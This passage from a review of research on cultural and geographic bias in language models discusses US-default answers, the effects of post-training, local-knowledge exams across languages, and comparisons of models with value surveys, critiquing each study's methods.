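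The holidays and calendar group has a bias of 0.20. Many countries share the American answers here (a weekend of Saturday and Sunday, for example), so the raw figure understates the problem. As a share of the maximum, the bias is slightly worse than for state and country. The group's five questions ask how many public holidays there are, which days make up the weekend, and when the working week, the school year and the fiscal year begin. None asks for the name of a holiday, so LocQA can't show whether a recent model would still include Thanksgiving in a list of holidays for a user in Cairo.

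The LocQA results suggest that Thanksgiving is a poor example of the English default. An answer that names the wrong festival is easy to notice and does little harm. But more than half of the LocQA questions concern the state and its infrastructure, where the US answer appeared four times as often as coincidence would predict, and a wrong phone code or driving age is harder to spot and causes more trouble. The low bias for law isn't reassuring either, because it rests on three questions. Two of them have yes-or-no answers (whether jaywalking can bring a fine and whether carrying pepper spray is illegal), so local and American answers often coincide.

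### Large countries and small ones

In languages that several countries share, models also favour some countries over others. To measure this, Mor-Lan and colleagues divide a country's share of a model's answers by its share of the answers in the dataset. If Peru's answers made up 5 percent of the Spanish dataset but 4 percent of a model's matches, Peru would score 0.8. A score below 1 means the model underrepresents the country.

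In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in English the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Scores rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in a country's number of speakers.

Population explains only 41 percent of the variation, however. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers and still scored low. The amount of text a country puts online probably matters too, though the study did not test this.

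A French speaker in Kinshasa may therefore get an answer that suits Paris, and a test that looked only for American answers would miss this. Assuming the United States when asked in English is one case of a wider tendency to assume the most prominent country. It stands out because models also assume the United States in languages that few Americans speak.

### What post-training changes

The team compared base models with their post-trained versions, using open models with 4 to 72 billion weights, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. They started every prompt with three sample questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2 and the largest ocean, so that both versions would give a short answer.

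US bias rose after post-training in every model family. It was also higher in larger models, both before and after post-training. However, bias towards some countries over others within a language generally fell.

Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to models giving several answers. Post-trained models gave more distinct answers per question, and this increase correlated strongly with the rise in US bias (r = 0.95). Its correlation with the fall in favouritism within languages was much weaker and could be due to chance (r = 0.47, p = 0.146). Their explanation is that post-training rewards helpfulness, so models learn to offer a range of answers, and the country they add is the United States.

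Some of that correlation is probably built into the measure, because an extra US answer raises both the number of answers and the US bias. The expected share also assumes one answer per question, so any model that gives longer lists will tend to score as more US-biased. In the extreme case, a model that listed the correct answer for every country would score 0.74, the worst possible result, even though it left out no local facts. The finding that post-training makes models include more US answers is solid, but it is less clear whether post-training makes them favour the United States over other foreign countries.

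### Dominance or caution

When a model doesn't know where the user lives, giving answers for several countries is sensible. The Korean response about phone codes began with the caveat that the code depends on the user's location. Reading two other codes after "+82" takes a user in Seoul only a second or two.

Caution explains why a model gives a list, but not why the United States is on it. Nearly everyone who writes in Korean and wants a local fact wants the South Korean one, and for the rest, Japan or China might be as good a guess as the United States. If models add American answers much more often than Japanese or German ones, they are treating the United States as the standard foreign country, which is a mild form of dominance. LocQA can't show whether they do, because its judge could choose only from the local answers and the US one, so the judge didn't record the Japanese code in the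 Korean response.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, scored such lists differently. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", in English and Chinese. They gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the 9-billion-weight Qwen 3.5. A bilingual annotator then labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it relied on. A response that set American rules beside Chinese ones counted as a comparison, where LocQA would have counted it as containing a US answer. The table combines the results for all seven models:

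| Prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries compared | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no extra instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| Chinese, no extra instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 36% |
| English, told to give a single answer | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Chinese, told to give a single answer | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

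When the models were told to give a single answer in English, the comparisons disappeared and most responses were based on US rules. In Chinese, the share based on US rules stayed at about 2 percent. This suggests that the models' caution does not hide an assumption, held in every language, that the user is American, since forcing a choice should have exposed that assumption in Chinese too.

Chinese may be a favourable case, since models have a great deal of Chinese text to learn from and most of it comes from one country. The study doesn't rule out a stronger American default in other languages, such as Hindi or Indonesian. The prompts also used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese user might find "Chinese rules" as wrong as American ones.

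Judging by the English rows, people in Lagos, Delhi or Dublin who ask in English about tax or unemployment benefit may well get American rules, particularly from a product whose developer has told the model to give a single answer. LocQA's average leaves this group out. Telling the models only to be direct and concise barely changed the share of English responses based on US rules, which was 25 percent, against 24 percent with no extra instruction.

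A small medical test supports the idea that models treat language as a clue to place. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages. The patient had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and nausea in the mornings. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30 percent of the English and Arabic runs, 20 percent of the Chinese, 13 percent of the Spanish and none of the Japanese or Hindi. When an English prompt put the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30 to 7 percent. Placing the patient in the United States raised the rate by 47 to 77 percentage points in the other languages but by only 10 in English, which could be due to chance. These results are consistent with the model already assuming that the patient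 was American when the prompt was in English.

Inferred location can't fully explain the differences, though. When the patient was explicitly in the United States, the rate was 97 percent in Chinese, 47 percent in Japanese and 40 percent in English. If the model were only using the language to infer the country and then following that country's medical practice, the three rates should have been about the same. Wong tested one model with one set of symptoms, and didn't compare its advice with doctors' advice.

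### When the prompt names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also ran LocQA with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" This removed most of the problem for the stronger models. More accurate models gave the US answer in a larger share of their remaining mistakes (r = 0.49 across all models, and 0.64 among those that answered more than 70 percent of questions correctly).

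The team takes this as a sign that greater capability won't remove the American default by itself. The correlation shows that American errors disappear more slowly than others as models improve, which is a weaker finding than that better models give more American answers. Suppose a weak model makes 100 mistakes, 20 of them American, and a strong model makes 40 mistakes, 12 of them American. The American share rises from 20 to 30 percent even though the number of American mistakes falls.

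Even when the prompt names the country, models make more errors on social norms than on hard facts. In *The Culture Within*, 58 to 75 percent of freely written answers matched the documented local norm when the prompt named the country, compared with 40 to 52 percent when it did not. The models were fairly small (8 to 27 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better.

### Filling in blanks

All these tests use direct questions. Much of what people want from a model is less direct, such as a story, a menu or a name for a character. Local facts come into such text without anyone asking for them.

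An early study of this kind took its title from a mistake. Given an Arabic sentence about going for a drink after prayer, GPT-4 suggested alcohol. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 Arabic sentences from Twitter and removed a name, dish, drink, city or similar item from each. They then compared how probable a model found Arab and Western items as fillers. Their score is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the model gave the Western item the higher probability:

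score = 100 × (pairs in which the Western item is more probable) ÷ (all pairs)

In 250 of the sentences, such as one mentioning "my Arab cooking skills", only an Arab item made sense, so a good model should have scored close to 0. Average scores ranged from 46 to 63 percent, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 62 percent. The range was almost the same, 46 to 62 percent, in the neutral sentences, where any item would fit.

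A score of 50 means no preference either way, so many of these models didn't favour Western items much. Explicitly mentioning Arab culture made almost no difference. The study is therefore better evidence that the models of 2023 ignored context than that they preferred the West. GPT-4 has no score because OpenAI did not release the probabilities the method requires.

Models trained only on Arabic did little better than the multilingual ones. To find out why, the team trained simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text and gave them the same test. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western results, followed by international news and text from the open web, while local news and tweets produced the least Western results. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects. Adding more Arabic text may therefore add less about Arab life than the number of words suggests.

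Local content can introduce distortions. When asked for stories about characters with Arab names, the models used "poor" and words for traditionalism more often than in stories about characters with Western names. Several stories opened with a hero born into a poor and modest family. Those stories would have scored well on a test that only counted local details.

Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, extended the method to nine Asian languages and tested Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3. Where only a local item fitted, the models still gave the Western one a higher probability, typically in 30 to 40 percent of comparisons. The scores were only slightly higher in neutral sentences. Alibaba's Qwen did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These figures are lower than the Arabic ones, but the languages differ and the two studies combine the probabilities of multi-part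 words in different ways, so the drop isn't evidence of progress. Both studies count continental Europe as well as North America as "Western", so they measure something broader than an English default, and a preference for lasagne counts as much as one for hamburgers.

### Dinners and advice

In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models write freely. In a typical prompt, they asked for about 50 words on "a person having dinner". Other prompts covered drinks, clothes, books, music and transport. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, in 13 languages and collected 500 responses to each prompt. A program picked out the cultural items and looked up each one's origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

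Their detailed results for Llama 3 don't suggest that it defaults to American items in every language. Most items, such as rice or a shirt, belong to no particular country. With no country named, 8.9 percent of the items in the Japanese texts came from Japan and 0.3 percent from the United States. In Turkish, the figures were 5.6 percent from Turkey and 0.4 percent from the United States. The gap was smaller in Hindi, with 4.4 percent from India and 3.2 percent from the United States. In the English texts, Italian items outnumbered American ones by about ten to one.

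That last figure shows a weakness in judging a text by where the things it mentions come from. Spaghetti comes from Italy, but a text about a family eating it for dinner could easily be set in Ohio. The measure also works badly for Arabic. The United Arab Emirates is the only Arab country among the 19 places covered, so Egyptian and Lebanese dishes don't count as local.

When the prompt named a country, items from that country became more common, and the increase was nearly always largest in English. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models respond more strongly to cultural cues in English because they were trained on so much English text. The difference is partly due to lower starting shares in English. For Llama 3, naming Japan raised the share of Japanese items by 22 points in English and 13 in Japanese, but the share had started at 0 percent in English and 9 percent in Japanese, so both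 ended at about 22 percent. The final share was higher in English for India (17 percent, against 13 in Hindi) but lower for Turkey (13 percent, against 18 in Turkish).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a general bias towards Western culture is too simple a description. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) also found mixed results. When no culture was named, models' metaphors for time, death and freedom were closest to those they produced for the United States, but their metaphors for family were not. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), however, Google's Gemma 2 responded to unspecific prompts with overwhelmingly Anglophone content.

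Requests for advice are closer to everyday use. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real conversations with chatbots, and removed anything tied to a culture. They asked five open models with 8 to 32 billion weights these questions in six languages. After translating the non-English answers into English, they had another model assign each answer to one of six cultural groups. That model matched most answers to the culture of their original language, so even culturally neutral questions produced advice with traces of a local culture.

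However, the judge had to choose one of the six cultures, with no option for "none in particular". A rupee sign or an Indian first name might have decided its choice, even if the advice itself was the same everywhere.

The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also got lower marks for quality than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. A Hindi speaker could therefore get advice that sounds Indian but is worse than what an English speaker gets, and counting American answers would not reveal this. Because a model did all the marking, it is unknown whether Indian readers would have found the local details accurate.

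## Exams of local knowledge in English and in the local language

Exams of local knowledge name the country in their prompts, so they test a model's knowledge of that country rather than its assumptions about where the user lives. A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but cannot produce it in the language of the question. To tell these apart, researchers usually ask each question in both the local language and English.

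### Early results

*BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about everyday life, such as what preschool children in a given country usually have as a snack. Five people from each of 16 countries and regions answered them, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. The 16 models tested, including GPT-4, averaged 79 percent on the United States in English and 12 percent on Ethiopia in Amharic.

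That gap combines the models' poor knowledge of Ethiopia with their poor Amharic. The models did better in English on questions about Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and West Java, where people speak Sundanese. For Spain and China, they did better in the local language. Myung and colleagues concluded that the local language helps once a model is good enough at it.

GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Both sets of questions were in Korean, so language can't explain the gap. Some of the model's errors don't come from defaulting to English-speaking culture. People who checked its wrong answers about North Korea found that they often described South Korean life, and it answered many kinds of food questions about West Java with seblak, a famous local dish.

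Even people from the same country answer such questions differently. The most popular answer in a country got an average of 3.16 votes out of five, so a typical snack is a less clear-cut fact than an emergency number.

The advantage for English was clearer in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, by Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024). They asked eight models about customs in China, India, Iran and Kenya, and the models scored higher in English in 26 of 32 comparisons. GPT-4 answered 81 percent of the questions about India correctly in English and 70 percent in Hindi, but it did slightly better in the local language on questions about China and Iran.

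### Widely documented facts and locally held ones

By 2026, the strongest models did better in the local language across a much wider range of countries. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most come from school, university, professional and licensing exams, and about 78 percent were previously unpublished. The instructions to the model name the country each question comes from.

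The team divided the questions into four kinds:

| Kind of question | What decides the answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Place-independent | The answer is the same everywhere | Algebra, laws of physics |
| Place-dependent | The same question has different answers in different places | Speed limits, voting age |
| Widely documented | A fixed fact about a place, easy to find in English | Capitals, major wars |
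| Locally held | A fixed fact about a place, found mainly in local or specialist sources | Folk customs, traditional instruments, minor historical figures |

Most of LocQA's questions, such as those about currencies and plugs, would count as place-dependent. The distinction between widely documented and locally held facts is new, and it is relevant to how English-heavy training might do harm. A model can learn the date of a country's independence from English text alone, but it is much less likely to learn the name of a village drum that way.

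The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, first in the local language and then in English. Each figure is an average over all the languages.

| Model | Place-independent | Widely documented | Locally held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
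| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 / 73.2 | 79.4 / 80.4 | 62.5 / 55.7 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 70.9 / 72.1 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 57.0 / 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 64.3 / 71.6 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 43.1 / 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 37.5 / 53.8 | 38.4 / 57.6 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

In the local language, the four commercial models (the top four rows) averaged 14.5 points lower on locally held facts than on widely documented ones. On the locally held facts, all four did better in the local language than in English, Gemini by almost 12 points. The models were recent but no longer the newest when the results came out in November 2026.

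Of the 19 open-weight models tested, only Gemma 4 had a higher overall score in the local languages than in English. The English lead was 12 points for the small Llama 3.1 but less than one point for Qwen 3.5 and the largest Gemma 3. Users of small, older models may therefore get more correct answers by asking in English, while users of leading commercial models will usually do better in their own language.

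The effect of using the local language can also vary between regions that share it. The models scored an average of 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about mainland China, but 1.2 points higher in English on questions about Hong Kong.

### GPT-5.5 as labeller and translator

The 14.5-point drop is partly circular because GPT-5.5 classified the questions. It labelled a fact as locally held if it judged that English sources rarely covered it, and it may have been more likely to give that label to facts it barely knew. Two people independently labelled 100 of the questions. Their labels matched GPT-5.5's an average of 79.5 percent of the time and each other's 76 percent of the time, so GPT-5.5's labels are reasonable but far from exact.

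GPT-5.5 also translated all the questions into English, and people did not fully check its work. A translation that garbles the name of a ritual lowers the English score and makes the local language look better by comparison. The largest subject in the collection is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and some of these, such as one about the spelling of a Persian word, may make no sense in English.

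Translation seems to have done some damage to the questions. Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in the local language on the place-independent questions, which require no local knowledge, although its English is presumably at least as good as its other languages. GPT-5.5's own translations may also have been easier for it than for other models. It narrowly beat Gemini in English overall (71.3 to 71.2) but trailed it in the local languages (77.5 to 79.7).

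One can roughly correct for poor translation by subtracting the language gap on place-independent questions from the gap on locally held ones. For Gemini, this gives:

(75.2 − 63.3) − (81.1 − 75.5) = 11.9 − 5.6 = 6.3 points

For the four commercial models, the corrected advantage of the local language is between 5 and 8 points on locally held facts and effectively zero (between −0.9 and +0.9 points) on widely documented facts. The local language therefore seems to help with facts that a model would learn mainly from local text, but not with facts that English text covers well. The correction isn't perfect, because translation may damage the names of rituals and dishes more than it damages algebra.

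### Separating knowledge from fluency

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) based *The Masked Advantage* on this kind of subtraction. They tested 79 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages other than English. They started from the idea that a raw score mixes fluency with knowledge. A model might have learned about a Telugu festival mainly from Telugu text but still score lower in Telugu than in English, because it is less fluent in Telugu.

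They measured the gap between the local language and English twice. On place-independent questions, the gap should reflect fluency alone. On local questions, it should reflect fluency and access to local knowledge together. Subtracting one from the other should leave the knowledge part:

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on place-independent questions)

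Each local question began with "In" and the name of the country, so this study too tests knowledge and not default assumptions.

The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, which makes it risky to subtract percentages. A fall from 95 to 90 percent doubles the number of mistakes, while a fall from 55 to 50 percent barely changes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability *θ*, and it predicts the probability of a correct answer as:

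P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 50 percent. Ability and difficulty are both measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P). The team gave each question one difficulty for both of its language versions, and gave each model a separate ability for every combination of language and question type. A language gap is the difference between a model's abilities in the two languages.

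On place-independent questions, the models' ability was on average 0.79 log-odds higher in English than in the local language, and it was higher in English for every model and every language. Adding 0.79 log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly in the local language would therefore have about a 69 percent chance in English, and an 80 percent chance would rise to about 90 percent.

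The picture changes on local questions. Zhang and colleagues grouped the languages by how much text and other data exist in them, and a negative gap means that English did better:

| Languages, from least to most data | Gap on place-independent questions | Gap on local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
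| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

In the row for Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch, the local languages and English almost tied on local questions (−0.07). That could look as if the choice of language made no difference. But the models had a handicap of 0.76 in those languages on questions that needed no local knowledge, and on local questions the handicap almost vanished. The knowledge gap is −0.07 − (−0.76) = +0.69. (The published table has 0.68, presumably because of rounding.)

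The knowledge gap was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language. It didn't grow with the amount of data in a language, but it did vary with a model's country of origin. In Chinese, the average gap was 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for others. In Arabic, it was 1.25 for models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for others, and in French, it was 1.05 for French models and 0.75 for others. These averages cover only six Chinese models, two from the United Arab Emirates and three French ones. Two models from a Europe-wide project showed no such benefit in French, Polish, Dutch or Greek.

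Extra training in one language had mixed results. Three models adapted to Greek or Polish had larger knowledge gaps than general models in those languages, while one Persian and one Arabic model had slightly smaller gaps. All five became more fluent, so the Persian and Arabic training may have taught the models the language without adding much knowledge of the place.

### How large is the advantage?

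The knowledge gap is probably too high because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. Translators put the place-independent questions from English into the other languages, whereas the local questions were translated from the local languages into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, the place-independent set favours English and the local set favours the local language, and both effects raise the gap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

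*INCLUDE-2.0* avoids this mismatch because all its translations are into English. The corrected advantage of its four commercial models on locally held facts is 0.2 to 0.3 when converted to log-odds, well below the averages of about 0.7 to 0.95 in *The Masked Advantage*. The models and languages also differ between the two papers, so translation may not explain the whole gap.

Guessing may also inflate the result. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on four-option questions in any language, so language gaps shrink as questions get harder. The Rasch model does not account for guessing. If the local questions were harder than the place-independent ones, some of the knowledge gap would appear even without any local advantage. Zhang and colleagues dropped models that scored 35 percent or less on any set, but this removes only the worst cases.

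Guessing can't explain why models sometimes scored higher in the local language than in English. On local questions, they averaged 0.48 log-odds higher in Chinese than in English, and 0.42 higher in French. The four commercial models also did better in the local language in most cases. Together with *INCLUDE-2.0*, these results are fairly good evidence that strong models recall local facts more easily in the local language, though the advantage is probably smaller than 0.7.

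Recent test results are mixed. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models on cultural sensitivity in seven countries, and they averaged 47.5 percent in both the local language and English. Models scored 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. One possible reason is that much of the writing that explains non-European customs, such as travel writing, is in English. Seven countries are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it suggests that the best language for questions about facts may not be the best for questions about etiquette.

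### Facts that models have but don't use

Changing the prompt can bring out facts that a model already holds, as naming the culture did for ChatGPT in 2023. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for hidden knowledge in six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. They chose topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages and asked about them in the other 11.

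Letting the models reason in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points, and having them use English instead raised it by 9. The best simple method was to ask the model to consider where the fact came from and then choose a language to reason in, which raised accuracy by 15 points. For a Hindi question about a Japanese local hero, for instance, the model might reason in Japanese. With this method, the models answered 53.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 51.0 percent when the researchers told them which language to use.

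A similar gain of 16 points appeared on facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Some errors on local knowledge therefore occur because a model fails to recall a fact it has learned. But almost half the answers about single-language subjects were still wrong, and switching languages can't help if the model never learned the fact.

A model can also learn a fact in English and fail to give it in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model that had learned about certain subjects only from English text. Of the facts it could give correctly in English, it got 39.9 percent right when asked in Persian, against a floor of 26.0 percent. More English text about Iran might therefore do little to help someone who asks in Persian.

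To find facts that models lack altogether, Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which their 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6 percent of the widely documented and locally held questions, but 34 percent for Ghana and 30 percent for Nigeria.

Those figures probably overstate the gaps in the best models' knowledge, because 19 of the 23 models were open-weight and many were small. Some of the questions may also be faulty. The models did worse than chance on about half of the Ghanaian questions, which means they tended to choose the same wrong option. The models may share an error, or the answer key may be wrong. A faulty key could also explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 32 percent on the Galician questions, even though Galician is very close to Portuguese.

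Assistants that search the web can look up facts they lack. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only the non-English article contained the answer, GPT-5.5 and four other large models found it about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open-weight models found it 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English.

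The language of the question still matters when models can search, however. When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Two people who asked the same question, one in French and one in English, could then get different answers from the same two articles.

### Exams that treat values as facts

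Some exams also score answers about customs and values as right or wrong. *MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested whether models could tell if particular actions respected local traditions. In one question, a guest at a birthday party in China gives the host a clock, which is an unlucky gift there. Llama 3.3 did best in English on most of the 13 cultures, while DeepSeek-V3 did best on Chinese culture in Chinese. Scores typically changed by 10 to 30 percent when the researchers reworded the questions, for example by replacing the clock with a box of tea. The models may therefore have recognised some familiar examples without firmly understanding the custom behind them.

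*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in this direction, with an exam on Chinese and Spanish culture under 140 headings, which range from parking rules to religion, gender roles, collectivism and "power distance" (how far people accept unequal authority). When tested in English, GPT-4o scored 92 percent on values and beliefs for both cultures. For Chinese culture, it scored lower on geography and customs (85 percent) and on regulations and policy (69 percent).

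This exam and the 2023 experiment tested different abilities, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one, in which facts were easier to get right than values. ChatGPT had to give opinions like those of a population, while GPT-4o had to recognise how written sources describe a society. GPT-4o also had an advantage because the researchers used it to select and summarise the web pages behind the answer key. Many of those pages came from Google searches, and about a fifth of the Spanish-language material came from culture and tourism sites.

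A sample question asks why colleagues in Spain often suggest coffee or drinks after a formal meeting. The correct answer is to build personal trust. This might appear in a guidebook for business travellers and may well be useful advice, but it is a generalisation, and many people in Spain probably suggest coffee simply because they want one.

Another question is about household roles in Spain. The expected answer is that families now share them more flexibly, but the supporting notes also describe women as traditionally responsible for most of the housework. A survey could show how many Spaniards accept each arrangement and whether older and younger people differ. An answer key that marks one arrangement as correct cannot represent that disagreement, but a question about the survey percentages could.

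*INCLUDE-2.0* has a milder version of this problem. Its place-dependent questions include some about disputed events and religious or political positions, and each has only one correct option. Romanou and colleagues warn that this can present a single authority's view as a fact about a whole region.

A high score on values also doesn't show what a model will recommend. *CultureScope* opens with a health chatbot that advises a Chinese user to put an elderly parent in a nursing home, without considering the duty that children owe their parents in traditional Chinese culture. The same chatbot might answer every exam question about that duty correctly. The user might also prefer a nursing home, and the chatbot could not learn this just from knowing what Chinese tradition expects.

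## Value surveys put to models in several languages

A survey records how many people chose each option, so unlike an exam that treats values as facts, it can represent a country whose people disagree. Researchers can translate survey questions and check whether asking a model in a different language brings its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

### Early comparisons

For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They gave the questions to a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its pretraining text was mostly English, and most of the people who rated its answers during post-training were North American.

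The team compared the probability that the model gave each option with the percentage of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so it is 1 when the two sets of percentages are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all.

When the questions were in English and named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish made little difference. Even in Russian, the model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians. When researchers instead asked how someone from Russia or China would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in the named country.

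A model's answers can match a country's more closely on average and still exaggerate its views on particular questions. About 31 percent of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default, but 73.9 percent when asked how a Russian would respond. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose it. The model's answers therefore implied a large difference between Russians and Americans on this question, where the survey found very little.

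Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested named countries on a much larger scale, but only in English. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories. When GPT-4o answered as an "average human being", it landed closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-3.5 Turbo landed closest to Sweden. The models gave answers typical of rich, liberal countries. "English default" only roughly describes these values, because English isn't the main language in several of the nearest countries.

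Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71 percent of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. GPT-4o matched Finland closely by default but poorly when asked to answer as a Finn, so a close default match doesn't show that a model can accurately report what people in that country think.

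In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without naming a culture, and collected 332,640 answers. Naming the culture brought the answers closer to those of local people than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.

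### Four ways to ask the same question

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the comparison with newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They chose 101 WVS questions that make sense in any country and put them to the models for 13 pairs of language and country:

- Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco;
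- English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States;
- Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico;
- French for Canada, Hindi for India, Russian for Russia and Chinese for China.

Each question came in four framings, all in the language of the pair:

| Framing | Words added to the question (for Egypt) |
|---|---|
| Language only | None |
| User's country | "I am from Egypt." |
| Role play | "Answer as if you are from Egypt." |
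| Forecast | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |

The team used two measures. Let B be the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer under one of the framings, and H the spread of local people's answers in the WVS. With d as a distance between 0 and 1:

shift = d(R, B)

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Shift measures how far the answer moved, and directional alignment measures how much closer to local people it came. Take an invented example, a statement with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Suppose that 60 percent of Egyptians strongly agree, 30 percent agree and 10 percent disagree. When the options have an order, the distance is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps (here, three). If the model says "disagree" in English, two changes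 of equal size have very different results:

| Model's answer | Distance from Egyptians | Shift | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disagree" (plain English) | (0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) ÷ 3 = 0.50 | | |
| Moves to "agree" | (0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 3 = 0.23 | 0.33 | +0.27 |
| Moves to "strongly disagree" | (0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Even the best possible answer here, "strongly agree", would leave a distance of 0.17, because Egyptians disagree with each other and the model can choose only one option.

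The averages for the four models were as follows, with shift first and directional alignment second:

| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.128 / +0.012 | 0.128 / −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.166 / +0.007 | 0.150 / +0.018 | 0.168 / +0.038 | 0.169 / −0.007 |
| Role play | 0.193 / +0.031 | 0.192 / +0.019 | 0.216 / +0.059 | 0.216 / +0.020 |
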